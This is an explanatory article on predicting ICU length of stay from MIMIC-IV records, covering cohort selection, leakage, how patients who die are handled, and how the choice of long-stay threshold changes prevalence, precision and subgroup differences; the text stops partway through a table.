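# Predicting intensive-care length of stay from MIMIC records: choosing the label threshold, testing for demographic shift and judging deployment risk

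## Intensive-care length of stay and the MIMIC database

Length of stay in intensive care is the time between a patient's admission to an intensive care unit (ICU) and discharge from it. Many models predict it from the first day's records, and much of this work uses MIMIC, a public database of records from one Boston hospital. Most of these models predict whether the stay will last longer than a fixed number of days.

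Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, plot the hospitalisation of a patient admitted to intensive care after a cardiac arrest. The patient went from the ICU to a general ward, then to the operating room, back to the ICU as planned after surgery, and finally home. At hour 24, nearly all of this is still to come. A model run at that point can use a day of vital signs, including frequent temperature readings taken because staff were controlling the patient's temperature. It can also use laboratory results and a few administrative facts such as age, sex, insurance and recorded race, but not the later operation. From these inputs it estimates the probability that this first ICU stay will last longer than, for instance, 2.5 days.

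The number of input features varies between models. Bharti, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Free and Group Conditional Online Conformal Prediction*, use length-of-stay prediction to test a method for putting error margins on predictions. They start from 169 first-day features, including scores for organ failure and for consciousness.

### Why hospitals want the answer

ICU beds are few and expensive. In *Bridging Graph and State-Space Modeling for Intensive Care Unit Length of Stay*, Zi, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2025) report that Germany has 29.2 ICU beds per 100,000 inhabitants and Portugal 4.2, and that a day of intensive care costs $2,000 to $5,000 per patient in developed countries. They also report that intensive care takes nearly 20% of US hospital costs, but their source for this figure dates from 1983. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Models for ICU Length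 of Stay Prediction*, a systematic review of 33 studies by Zepeda-Lugo, Insfran-Rivarola and colleagues (2026), puts the share between 13.4% and 20%, which is probably the safer figure to quote.

The most direct use of a prediction is bed planning. If the nurse in charge of a twelve-bed unit has good reason to expect that eight of today's patients will still be there in two days, the hospital can decide now how many operations to schedule that need an ICU bed afterwards. Zepeda-Lugo and colleagues also list staffing and early discharge planning, which helps because a rehabilitation place, for example, can take days to arrange. Managers also want to compare units, and predictions give them a baseline. A unit whose patients stay much longer than their condition on arrival would suggest deserves a closer look. These benefits are still mostly hoped for, and the same reviewers caution that accuracy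 leads to better care only after prospective validation, integration into clinical work and proper measurement of the effects on patients.

Length of stay is an awkward thing to predict because illness is only one of its causes. It is a large one: Zi and colleagues give one or two days for recovery from cardiac surgery, against weeks of intensive care for some patients with sepsis or acute lung failure. But death ends a stay as well. In version 2.2 of MIMIC-IV, 11.6% of ICU stays belonged to patients who died in hospital, and a patient who dies ten hours after arrival has, on paper, a very short stay. (Whether to keep such patients is one of the choices a researcher makes in selecting a cohort.)

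Length of stay also depends on the rest of the hospital. A patient who is fit to leave intensive care on Tuesday morning stays until Wednesday if no ward bed is free, and some units keep patients overnight whom others would discharge in the evening. A blood sample from day one reflects none of this. A model trained in one hospital therefore learns that hospital's discharge habits along with the clinical reasons for longer stays, and the two are hard to separate afterwards.

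### The database and its versions

MIMIC stands for Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston produce it from the hospital's routine records. Researchers get access after they complete training in human-subjects research and sign a data use agreement.

The original MIMIC covered about 90 patients. MIMIC-III, published in 2015, covers adults admitted to the hospital's ICUs between 2001 and 2012, and much of the older literature uses it. MIT's *MIMIC-IV Database Release* (2020) introduced its successor in August 2020. MIMIC-IV begins in 2008, so the two databases share several years of admissions at the same hospital. Anyone who trains on MIMIC-III and tests on MIMIC-IV has to restrict the test set to later years, or some test patients will also be in the training data.

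MIMIC-IV version 2.2, released in January 2023, has 73,181 ICU stays from 2008 to 2019. Version 3.0 added the years 2020 to 2022 and brought the total to 94,458 stays by 65,366 patients, according to the database's documentation, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024). Version 3.1, released in October 2024, only fixed small errors. PhysioNet (2026), which distributes the data, still listed it as the current release in November 2026. Two papers that report results on MIMIC-IV may therefore use datasets that differ by more than 21,000 stays, including every stay from the pandemic.

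A "stay" here means a continuous period in units that the hospital classes as intensive care. Changing beds does not end a stay, but a patient who leaves intensive care and returns starts a second one, so the cardiac arrest patient has two. The maintainers found no reliable way to tell a planned return from an unexpected relapse, and they leave that distinction to the researcher.

### How long people stay

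Most stays are short and a few are extremely long. Brown University's *Dataset Demographics* gives a median of 1.97 days over all 94,458 stays, with the middle half between 1.09 and 3.86 days. The few long stays raise the mean far above the median. For example, if nine patients stay two days and one stays 140, the median is 2 days and the mean is 15.8. In the cohort of 65,347 stays that Zi and colleagues extracted, the median is 1.9 days, the mean is 3.5 days and the longest stay is 140 days.

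A quarter of all stays end within about 26 hours, so a prediction at hour 24 comes almost too late to be useful for those patients. A label threshold of 2.5 days falls between the median and the upper quartile, so between a quarter and a half of all stays count as long. Predicting the exact number of days works poorly. Bharti and colleagues, working with stays of at least a day, report an average error of 2.23 days, which is more than the median stay in the whole database. This large error is one good reason to use a yes-or-no label instead, as 19 of the 33 studies in the review by Zepeda-Lugo and colleagues did, although their thresholds ranged from 48 hours to 14 days.

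The skew also appears outside Boston. *TWICE* (2026), which describes a model for forecasting the course of ICU patients, uses a separate set of 236,906 stays that began between 2017 and 2025. The median stay is 2.0 days, the middle half range from 1.0 to 4.2 days, and 178,506 stays (75%) were ongoing at 24 hours. The comparison with MIMIC-IV is only approximate, because a transfer between two ICUs starts a new stay in those records, whereas MIMIC-IV joins consecutive ICU transfers into one.

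### Shifted dates

To protect privacy, the maintainers of MIMIC-IV shift all of a patient's dates by a single random offset, into the years 2100 to 2200. This preserves intervals exactly, so length of stay is unaffected, but it hides the true calendar dates. Each patient has one "anchor" year in the shifted timeline and a three-year group showing roughly which real year it represents. If the anchor year is 2158 and the group is 2011–2013, that patient's admissions in 2158 really took place in one of those three years. Another patient's admission in 2158 may date from 2019.

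MIMIC-IV introduced the groups, which allow only a rough test of whether a model trained on earlier patients still works on later ones. Bharti and colleagues' method is meant for patients arriving one after another, but they could not recover the true order and assigned patients to their training and test sets at random.

### Who the patients are, and who says so

MIMIC-IV stores each patient's age and administrative gender, with everyone over 89 listed as 91. Race, insurance, language and marital status come from the hospital's admission system. According to MIT's online documentation, the hospital records these fields at every admission, so a patient's entries can change from one admission to the next.

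The race field needs particular caution. *Potential source of bias in AI models* (Abu Hussein, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) reports that patients or their relatives generally supply it, and that care providers fill it in when neither can. Providers seem likely to do this most often for patients who are too ill to speak. The University of Michigan's *Same ER. Same patient. Different visit. Different race and ethnicity?* found that 1.7% of adults with repeat emergency visits to the same Michigan hospital or health system had a different race or ethnicity on file at different visits.

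The table shows the mix that Bharti and colleagues found in about 66,000 MIMIC-IV stays. They kept stays of at least one day and dropped patients who died before discharge. Men accounted for about 57% of the stays.

| Recorded race | Share of stays | Insurance | Share of stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 67.5% | Medicare (mainly people over 65) | 54.3% |
| Unknown or other | 14.4% | Private | 27.0% |
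| Black | 10.7% | Medicaid (people on low incomes) | 15.0% |
| Hispanic | 4.0% | Unknown or other | 3.7% |
| Asian | 3.0% | No charge | under 0.1% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.2% | | |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 0.1% | | |
| Multiple | 0.1% | | |

The second-largest racial group consists of patients with no usable record of race. The "multiple" group has only roughly 60 stays, too few to measure a model's performance with any confidence. The groups also depend partly on how researchers combine the raw field's thirty or so values. For example, Bharti and colleagues count Portuguese patients as White, while Brown University groups them with Hispanic patients.

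Insurance shares depend on the database version. In version 2.2, the field had only Medicaid, Medicare and "other", and Medicaid covered 7.6% of ICU stays, about half the share in the table. The added years and different selection may explain some of the increase, but a good part of it is probably relabelling, because version 3.0 introduced finer insurance categories. Insurance also overlaps with race. Among the sepsis patients Abu Hussein and colleagues studied, 14.2% of non-White patients had Medicaid, compared with 5.0% of White patients, so a model without the race field still gets some information about race from insurance.

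Recorded race alone has almost no relation to length of stay in these data. *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (2025) gives median ICU stays in MIMIC-IV of 1.85 days for White patients and 1.80 days for African-American patients. This 72-minute gap is statistically significant only because the cohort is so large. Among the sepsis patients the order reverses, with 3.13 days for White patients and 3.21 for non-White patients. In the Australian and New Zealand records that the paper also analyses, Indigenous patients have a median stay about six hours longer than the majority. Any link a model finds between race and long stays therefore probably depends on where the records come from and which patients the researcher kept.

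Patient demographics at other hospitals can be quite different from those at MIMIC's Boston hospital. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026) tabulates twelve of the 208 US hospitals in the eICU database, and the share of patients who are Black ranges from about 1% to 53%. The share also varies by admission type within MIMIC-IV. In the paper's sample, Black patients accounted for 9.9% of emergency admissions and 4.5% of elective ones.

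### Measures and kinds of shift

Predicting whether an ICU patient will stay longer than 2.5 days is a binary classification problem. The 2.5-day label threshold defines which stays count as "long". The model gives each patient a probability of a long stay, and the hospital flags patients whose probability is above a separate decision cut-off, such as 0.5.

Prevalence is the share of stays labelled long, here 40%. If the researcher raises the label threshold to seven days and only one of the ten patients stays that long, prevalence drops to 10% even though the patients are the same.

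AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a model ranks long-stay patients above short-stay ones. Four long-stay and six short-stay patients make 24 pairs with one of each. If the model gives the long-stay patient the higher probability of a long stay in 18 of those pairs, the AUROC is 18/24, or 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A subgroup's AUROC counts only pairs in which both patients belong to the subgroup.

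If a model is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 patients given a 30% probability of a long stay will have one. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Halving every probability leaves the AUROC unchanged, but a hospital that adds up the probabilities to estimate how many beds it needs will get half the original estimate. Zepeda-Lugo and colleagues found that 16 of their 33 studies reported AUROC and very few reported calibration, which poorly suits the bed planning that such studies usually give as their purpose.

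An in-distribution test uses patients like those in training. Zi and colleagues, for example, train on a random 70% of their MIMIC-IV patients and test on a held-out 15%. An out-of-distribution test uses patients who differ systematically from those in training, such as those of the eICU hospital where 53% are Black. If AUROC is 0.80 in the first test and 0.72 in the second, the shift gap is −0.08. Only 3 of the 33 reviewed studies tested their model on data from other institutions or populations.

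Textbooks distinguish three forms of shift between training and use:

- Covariate shift: the mix of inputs changes but their meaning does not, as when a hospital starts to admit older patients and treats each age as before.
- Label shift: the share of long stays changes while long-stay and short-stay patients each look as they did, as when another unit takes over a random half of the short-stay patients.
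- Concept shift: the same inputs now go with a different chance of a long stay, as when a shortage of ward beds keeps recovered patients in the ICU.

Moving a model to a new hospital usually causes a mixture of these shifts. If the link between recorded race and long stays reverses and everything else stays the same, the change is a concept shift for a model that uses race as an input.

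## Selecting the patients and the moment of prediction

Before training a model, a researcher has to decide which stays to include and at what hour of the stay the model will make its prediction. These decisions change the share of long stays in the data and determine which patients a hospital can later use the model for.

Published studies differ widely in which patients they include and when they make the prediction. Wang, McDermott and colleagues (2019) released *MIMIC-Extract*, a program that turns the raw tables of MIMIC-III into a standard cohort with hourly measurements. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) used an early version of it to study how model performance degrades over time as hospital practice changes. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022)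 studied a similar problem in MIMIC-IV. The table compares the cohorts in these three papers with that of Bharti and colleagues.

| | Wang and colleagues | Nestor and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Bharti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV | MIMIC-IV |
| Age | 15 or over | over 15 | 18 or over | no limit given |
| Stays per patient | first only | first only | one at random | all that qualify |
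| Minimum stay | 12 hours (30 for length-of-stay tasks) | 36 hours | 4 hours | 1 day |
| Maximum stay | under 10 days | none given | none given | none given |
| Inputs end at | hour 24 | hour 24 | hour 4 | hour 24 |
| Gap before earliest discharge | 6 hours | 12 hours | none | none |
| Outcome | over 3 or over 7 days in total | over 3 days in total | over 3 days after hour 4 | number of days |
| Deaths | kept | kept | kept | dropped if before discharge |
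| Size | 34,472 (before the 30-hour rule) | 21,877 | 38,867 | about 66,000 |

The first two cohorts both consist of first stays from the same database, but one is more than a third smaller. Its higher minimum stay probably explains most of the difference, because so many patients leave within a day and a half.

### What each rule does

The age limit matters least. Setting it at 15 or 18 makes little difference, because patients under 30 make up only 5% of the cohort that Wang and colleagues extracted. MIMIC-III hides ages above 89 by recording them as 300, and MIMIC-Extract passes this value on unchanged, so a user who doesn't correct it will train a model on false ages.

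Keeping only first stays removes readmitted patients, who Wang and colleagues think need to be handled separately in a model. In version 3.0 of MIMIC-IV, this rule would discard 29,092 of the 94,458 stays (31%). It also prevents the same person from appearing in both the training and test sets, but splitting the data by patient does that without discarding any stays. A hospital can apply the rule at the bedside, since it usually knows about earlier stays, but it then needs another tool for returning patients. Guo and colleagues instead kept one random stay per patient. Someone with five stays then counts once, so patients who return often are rarer in the data than in the unit.

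Requiring a minimum stay of a few hours removes recording errors and very brief observation stays. Setting the minimum at the hour of prediction is also harmless, because patients who have already left don't need a prediction.

The maximum stay is harder to defend. Wang and colleagues exclude stays of ten days or more, and one of their benchmark tasks is to predict stays of over seven days. All the long stays in that task therefore last between seven and ten days, and the model never learns from patients who stay longer. A hospital would still run the model on these patients, because nobody can tell at hour 24 who will stay past day ten.

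The usual observation window is the first 24 hours. *Development and validation of a nomogram*, which describes a model for heart attack patients, gives as reasons that the first laboratory results are in by then and that established ICU severity scores use the same window. An earlier prediction leaves more time to act but uses less data. *Predicting ICU Length of Stay Using Engineered Temporal and Physiological Features* (2025) proposes predicting at 6 hours for triage, at 12 hours for staffing and transfers, and at 24 hours for discharge planning. The paper names MIMIC-IV as its source but describes a database of stays from many US hospitals in 2014 and 2015, so its results should not count as MIMIC results. Guo and colleagues predict after only four hours and partly make up for the short window with records from before the ICU admission, some of them more than 180 days old.

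Which stays are labelled long also depends on when the count starts. If the three days start at hour 4, a long stay is one that lasts more than 76 hours in total. Nestor and colleagues count from admission, so a patient still present at hour 24 needs to stay only two more days to be labelled long.

### The gap between inputs and outcome

Wang and colleagues give two reasons for leaving a gap between the last input and the outcome. Staff need time to respond to a prediction, and without a gap the inputs may already reveal the outcome. In their example, a model uses the first 48 hours of data and a patient dies at hour 48.5. The inputs probably include the staff's last emergency treatments, so the model detects what the staff already know. Discharge can cause the same problem. If a patient leaves at hour 24.5, nurses may well have removed lines and stopped frequent measurements by hour 23.

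To create the gap, Wang and colleagues include only patients who stay at least 30 hours, which they consider essential for any valid benchmark. But *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a practical guide to building hospital prediction models, advises researchers never to use data from after the moment of prediction to select patients. The 30-hour requirement conflicts with this advice because nobody knows at hour 24 who will still be in intensive care at hour 30.

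A researcher can satisfy both demands by running the model at hour 30 on inputs that end at hour 24. The cohort stays the same, and by hour 30 the hospital knows which patients belong to it. The 36-hour minimum similarly suits a model that runs at hour 36 on inputs that end at hour 24. If a hospital runs either model at hour 24, some of its patients will leave within hours, and the training data contain no patients who left that early.

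### One cohort under two sets of rules

Suppose 1,000 adults have their first ICU stay, and the label threshold is 2.5 days (60 hours). The numbers are invented but roughly follow the distribution in MIMIC-IV.

| Length of stay | Patients | Of whom died in the ICU |
|---|---|---|
| Under 24 hours | 210 | 15 |
| 24 to 30 hours | 90 | 5 |
| 30 to 36 hours | 80 | 5 |
| 36 to 60 hours | 240 | 15 |
| 60 hours to 10 days | 320 | 25 |
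| 10 days or more | 60 | 15 |

Of all 1,000 patients, 380 have a long stay, a prevalence of 38%. The MIMIC-Extract rules for length-of-stay tasks (at least 30 hours, under 10 days) leave 640 patients, 320 of them with a long stay, which raises prevalence to 50%. The rules of Nestor and colleagues (at least 36 hours, no maximum) leave 620 patients, including all 380 with a long stay, which raises prevalence to 61%. The two selected cohorts are almost the same size and use the same long-stay threshold, but their prevalence differs by 11 percentage points.

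This affects predictions as well as comparisons between papers. Suppose a hospital runs a model trained on the 61% cohort at hour 24, when 790 of the 1,000 patients are still present. With no useful inputs, the model would give each patient a 61% chance of a long stay, so the hospital would expect about 484 long stays when the actual number is 380. Useful inputs would reduce this error, but the model's training data included no patients who left between hours 24 and 36.

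A model for patients still present after 24 hours is no use at the door. Most of its inputs do not exist yet, and 210 of the 1,000 arrivals will leave before the model is due to run. Its output also has a narrower meaning: the chance of a long stay *given that* the patient is still there at hour 24. In this cohort that chance is 48% on average. To get the average chance at admission, the hospital has to multiply it by the chance of still being there at hour 24:

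0.48 × 0.79 = 0.38

For an individual patient the second factor needs a model of its own, trained on what staff know at arrival.

### Patients who die

If the researcher keeps deaths in the data without handling them separately, a patient who dies on day 2 gets the same label as one who recovers and leaves that day. *Statistical analysis of a cluster-randomized clinical trial*, the analysis plan for a Brazilian trial of remote support for ICUs, therefore treats length of stay as a mixture of two processes, time to discharge alive and time to death.

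Many researchers avoid the problem by dropping patients who die, as Bharti and colleagues did. In the invented cohort this barely changes prevalence. Of the 790 patients present at hour 24, 65 die in the ICU, and without them prevalence falls only from 48% to 47%. The damage is concentrated among the sickest patients. Imagine 100 of them at hour 24, all with similar readings:

- 40 die before 2.5 days
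- 15 leave alive before 2.5 days
- 45 stay longer, and 10 of these die later

Among these 100 patients, the true chance of a long stay is 45%. After the researcher excludes the 50 who die, 35 of the remaining 50 have a long stay, so a model trained on them learns to predict 70%. For ten similar patients, the hospital would expect to need seven beds for long stays but would need only four or five. The exclusion also doubles the apparent chance of leaving alive within 2.5 days, from 15% to 30%.

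Brock, Barnes and colleagues (2011), in *How to handle mortality when investigating length of hospital stay*, object to excluding patients who die, because the admitting doctor would have to know in advance who was going to die to use the resulting estimate. They compare the alternatives on ten invented pneumonia patients. Five become clinically stable within seven days, two die before stabilizing (on days 3 and 5), and three are still unstable on day 7. The estimated chance of reaching stability by day 7 is 50% when all patients are counted and rises to 62% when the deaths are excluded.

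Another common method is to censor patients at death, treating them as if observation had stopped and they might still recover later. This gives 57%, an estimate of what would happen if nobody died in hospital.

A competing-risk model treats death as a separate event that rules out the other one. For discharge, the calculation goes day by day. Let S(u−1) be the chance of still being in the unit at the end of day u−1, and h(u) the share of those patients who leave alive on day u. The chance of leaving alive by day t is then

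F_alive(t) = S(0)·h(1) + S(1)·h(2) + … + S(t−1)·h(t)

and the chance of dying by day t, F_death(t), comes from the same sum with the daily death rate in place of h. The chance of a stay longer than c days is what remains:

P(long) = 1 − F_alive(c) − F_death(c)

In the pneumonia example, stability takes the place of discharge, so the first sum is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.5. The deaths add up to 0.2, which leaves 0.3 for the three patients who are still unstable.

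With one fixed threshold and complete records of every stay, a researcher can use an ordinary classifier with three outcomes (still in the ICU, left alive, died) instead of survival analysis. The classifier estimates the same three probabilities.

Keeping deaths in the data and modelling them as a competing event can both be used at the moment of prediction, because neither requires knowing who will die. Labelling early deaths as "short" stays is good enough for counting beds, since the bed becomes free either way. It is a poor choice where people will read "short" as a good outcome. For example, a manager comparing units on this label could mistake a high early death rate for efficiency. The three-outcome model, which separates death from short and long stays, is clearly better for that comparison.

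### Leakage

Leakage means that a model's inputs contain information that would not be available at the moment of prediction. Diagnosis codes often cause it. In MIMIC, professional coders assign them after discharge, and the database does not record when a doctor first made each diagnosis. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict in-hospital death from these codes alone. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.976 on held-out admissions, and its strongest predictors included the codes for cardiac arrest and brain death.

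A review of 100 much-cited prediction studies that used MIMIC found that 92 predicted an event within the same admission. Of those, 37 used diagnosis codes from that admission as inputs, even though the documentation of both MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV warns against it. Using these codes to predict length of stay probably creates a further problem, because the longer a patient stays, the more complications there are to code.

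Codes from earlier admissions are much safer. Guo and colleagues used those and left out diagnoses and procedures from the first four hours of the ICU stay. Some codes carry a "present on admission" flag, but this doesn't solve the problem because, as Ramadan and colleagues point out, coders assign the flag afterwards too.

Laboratory results can leak in a less obvious way. If a nurse draws blood at hour 23.5 and the result arrives at hour 25, a model running at hour 24 cannot use it, but a researcher who selects results by sampling time will still include it. Ramadan and colleagues therefore recommend selecting results by when the hospital's system stored them.

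Information from test patients can also leak into the training data, for instance when a researcher fills in missing values with an average over the whole dataset. To prevent this, Albu and colleagues advise splitting the data before any other processing.

### Missing measurements as a signal

Nestor and colleagues extracted 181 laboratory values and vital signs for each hour, and more than 90% of the entries were missing. After they merged equivalent measurements, such as three kinds of glucose test, 78% were still missing. Many of these gaps mean little, since doctors don't repeat a blood count every hour, but others are informative. Doctors often order a lactate test because they fear a patient's tissues are short of oxygen, so the order itself is evidence of concern before the result comes back.

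To preserve this signal, Nestor and colleagues and Wang and colleagues give the model three numbers for each variable and hour: the latest value, whether staff measured it in that hour, and the time since the last measurement. If a patient's lactate is 4.1 at hour 3 and the next test is at hour 9, the entries for hour 6 are 4.1, 0 and 3. *Predicting ICU Length of Stay Using Engineered Temporal and Physiological Features* uses a simpler method, counting how often staff took each measurement.

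Bharti and colleagues replace missing values with the average from the training set. Without an added indicator of which values were missing, this hides that a test never took place. It also gives untested patients the average lactate of tested ones, who are probably sicker. Discarding patients with incomplete records is worse, because the cohort then consists largely of people for whom a doctor thought every test necessary. Zepeda-Lugo and colleagues found both methods and several others in their review, and many studies did not properly report how they had handled missing values.

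Albu and colleagues note that which tests staff order depends on the hospital's procedures as well as on the patient. If a model learned at one hospital to associate a lactate test with severe illness, it will treat routine samples as warning signs at another hospital that measures lactate in every patient on arrival.

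## Choosing the threshold that defines a long stay

There is no standard number of days that makes a stay long, and studies of patients from the same Boston hospital have used at least five different thresholds. *Learning Invariant Representations with Missing Data* (2021), which contains the experiment that reverses the link between recorded race and long stays, uses 2.5 days. Wang and colleagues use three days for one task and seven for another. *Evaluating the Fairness of the MIMIC-IV Dataset and a Baseline Algorithm* (Kakadiaris, 2024) and *Integrating Probabilistic Trees and Causal Networks for Clinical and Epidemiological Data* (2025) both use four. *A risk nomogram for predicting prolonged intensive care unit stays* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses five for patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways.

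The review by Zepeda-Lugo and colleagues includes 19 studies with a yes-or-no label, of which five set the threshold at seven days and two at more than five days. The full range, from over 48 hours to 14 days or more, somewhat exaggerates the disagreement because the 14-day threshold comes from a study of whole hospital stays. The thresholds listed for ICU stays alone still range from one to ten days, including 9.08 days for heart-transplant patients. The reviewers suggest that thresholds of up to a week may identify early deterioration, while longer ones may identify slow recovery.

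### Where the numbers come from

A threshold near the median splits the patients into two groups of similar size. This gives the model many examples of both, and it can't reach a high accuracy by predicting that every stay is short. Among patients who stay at least a day, the 2.5-day threshold comes close to an even split. The drawback is that ordinary stays then count as long, and a hospital can't give special attention to half its patients.

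A threshold that falls on a half day, such as 2.5 days, has a small practical advantage. Suppose most patients arrive and leave in the afternoon. For someone admitted at 3 p.m., a three-day threshold gives different labels to discharges at 2 p.m. and 4 p.m. on the same afternoon. A 2.5-day threshold falls at 3 a.m., when hardly anyone leaves, so the label depends much more on the day of discharge than on the hour.

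Kakadiaris chose four days because it was the mean stay of patients who stayed over 24 hours. In the test data, 2,656 of 9,156 stays (29%) were at least that long. A few very long stays can move the mean a good deal. In *A predictive model for the early identification of patients at risk*, Kramer and Zimmerman (2010) studied 343,555 admissions to 83 US ICUs and found a mean stay of 4.21 days and a median of 2.14. Stays over 30 days made up 1% of admissions and 12.5% of all ICU days. Excluding them would lower the mean, and any threshold set at it, by half a day to about 3.7 days.

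Cheng and colleagues note that there is no universally agreed definition of a long stay and use the 75th percentile of their own sample. This makes the share of long stays predictable (25.4% in their case) and identifies a group small enough to deserve attention. However, the threshold in days depends on the patients. It is about five days for their COPD patients, four for the heart attack patients in *Development and validation of a nomogram*, and 3.86 for MIMIC-IV as a whole. If a hospital recalculates the percentile every year, about a quarter of its patients will always have long stays, even if every stay becomes a day shorter.

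An advantage of percentiles is that a researcher can choose one before seeing any results. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* explains that splitting data at the median or another percentile fixed in advance introduces no bias. It warns against trying several cuts and keeping the one with the smallest p-value. Training models on four different labels and publishing only the model with the highest AUROC creates the same problem.

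Kramer and Zimmerman instead looked for the point when clinicians might start to worry. They chose day 5 because complications and the response to treatment have had time to show by then, and because about a fifth of patients are still in the unit. Patients who stayed longer than five days made up 21% of admissions but used 63% of ICU days. Staff can also intervene for such patients, for example by arranging a palliative care consultation, early mobility therapy or a move to a long-term ventilation unit. However, Kramer and Zimmerman chose the day by looking at the distribution of stays, so the threshold rests on their own judgement of when clinicians worry. *Integrating Probabilistic Trees and Causal Networks* calls its four-day groups "clinically meaningful", but a reader would need to know what staff do differently after day four to judge that claim.

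The best way to choose a threshold is to base it on a decision that depends on the predicted length of stay. If a unit arranges a family meeting for everyone it expects to stay more than five days, then five days is the right threshold, regardless of how lengths of stay are distributed. Zepeda-Lugo and colleagues give the example of ventilators, which a hospital can allocate differently if it expects a stay of eight days instead of six. Labels chosen this way are harder to compare across hospitals, since hospitals with different routines will define a long stay differently.

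A fixed threshold is less suited to bed planning than it seems, because patients arrive at different times. To predict which beds will be free at noon on Thursday, a hospital would need a threshold of 60 hours for a patient who arrived at midnight on Monday night and 90 hours for one who arrived at 6 p.m. on Sunday.

### "Four days or more" and "more than four days"

Where hospitals record length of stay in whole days, the choice between "at least" and "more than" greatly affects how many stays count as long. Of the 7,571 heart attack patients in *Development and validation of a nomogram*, 28.33% stayed four days or more and 14.69% stayed more than four days. The difference is the 1,033 patients with a recorded stay of exactly four days. The study counts these as long stays and explains why.

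MIMIC-IV stores the times of admission and discharge, and almost nobody stays exactly 96 hours, so the label in Kakadiaris ("four days or more") and the one in *Integrating Probabilistic Trees and Causal Networks* ("greater than 4 days") are practically the same. They differ if a researcher first rounds the stays to whole days. A stay of 4.6 days rounded down, or 3.2 days rounded up, becomes 4 days, which is long under the first definition and short under the second.

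Published definitions also contain mistakes. Kramer and Zimmerman define a prolonged stay as five days or more in their text but as more than five days in a table heading, which is harmless because they measured stays to the minute. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) presents 15 tasks for testing how well models perform when the population changes, one of which is to predict long ICU stays in MIMIC-III. Its summary table defines a long stay as at least three *hours*, but its appendix gives more than three *days*. The appendix must be right, because the cohort includes only stays of at least 12 hours and a three-hour threshold would label all of them long.

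A more troubling case is *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME* (Hooman, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on making predictions fairer across subgroups. It defines one task both as predicting stays of seven days or more and as predicting stays of more than three days. The label is positive for 14.80% of patients, which points to seven days, because more than a quarter of all stays in MIMIC-IV last over three days. Hooman and colleagues used similar patients from MIMIC-III and dropped everyone who stayed under 30 hours, which raises the share of longer stays. Their model also reaches an AUROC of 1.00, whereas the best model of Wang and colleagues reached 0.76 at seven days. A perfect score from first-day data probably means that the inputs reveal the answer, so it would be unwise to rely on this result under either definition.

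### What happens to the measures when the threshold moves

Wang and colleagues trained the same kinds of model on the same cohort with each of their two thresholds. The table shows the results for a random forest, which averages many decision trees, with a decision cut-off of 0.5.

| Measure | Over 3 days | Over 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.736 | 0.764 |
| Accuracy | 69.5% | 92.3% |
| F1 score | 0.595 | 0.000 |

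Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly. The F1 score combines the share of long stays that the model flags with the share of its flags that are right. The seven-day model has much better accuracy but an F1 score of zero, which means that it correctly flagged essentially no long stays. About 92% of the patients had short stays, so a model that calls every stay short is right about 92% of the time.

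AUROC avoids this trap but can hide another one. Take a model with a sensitivity of 0.70 (it flags 70% of long stays) and a specificity of 0.70 (it leaves 70% of short stays unflagged), and run it on 1,000 patients. At a prevalence of 40%:

- 400 patients have long stays, and the model flags 280 of them.
- 600 have short stays, and it flags 180 of them by mistake.
- A flag is right in 280 of 460 cases, or 61%.

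Now suppose a higher label threshold reduces prevalence to 15%, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same:

- 150 patients have long stays, and the model flags 105 of them.
- 850 have short stays, and it flags 255 of them by mistake.
- A flag is right in 105 of 360 cases, or 29%.

The general formula for the share of flags that are right, called precision or positive predictive value, is

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

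The model separates long from short stays equally well at 40% and 15% prevalence, but a nurse who acts on its flags will usually be right at 40% and usually wrong at 15%. Among patients it doesn't flag, the model is correct for 78% at 40% prevalence and 93% at 15%, so a model for rare long stays may still be useful for identifying patients who will probably leave soon.

In the heart attack study, test-set sensitivity was 64.8% and specificity was 68.3%. At 28.33% prevalence, the formula gives a precision of 45%, which matches the reported 44.7%. If a long stay were instead defined as "more than four days" and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, precision would fall to 26%.

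The study repeated its whole analysis with this stricter label, which in whole-day records is the same as five days or more. AUROC in the test set hardly changed (from 0.709 to 0.715), and seven of the nine original predictors remained in the model. Calibration became worse, and the new model overestimated risk for the patients with the highest predicted risk of a long stay. This is not surprising, since the model had only half as many long stays to learn from. Someone who checked only AUROC would conclude that the threshold barely matters and miss that the probabilities a planner would use had become less reliable.

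### How the threshold changes the link with a subgroup

The threshold also affects how strongly a subgroup and the label go together. Consider two invented subgroups, A and B, with median stays of 2.4 and 2.8 days. In both, the logarithm of the stay follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.8, which gives many short stays and a long tail. The share of patients who stay longer than c days is

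P(stay > c) = 1 − Φ((ln c − ln median) / 0.8)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. For subgroup A and a threshold of 2.5 days, the expression in brackets is 0.05, and 48% of patients stay longer.

| Label threshold | Long stays in A | Long stays in B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 days | 48% | 56% | 8 points | 1.16 |
| 3 days | 39% | 47% | 8 points | 1.19 |
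| 4 days | 26% | 33% | 7 points | 1.25 |
| 5 days | 18% | 23% | 5 points | 1.31 |
| 7 days | 9% | 13% | 4 points | 1.39 |
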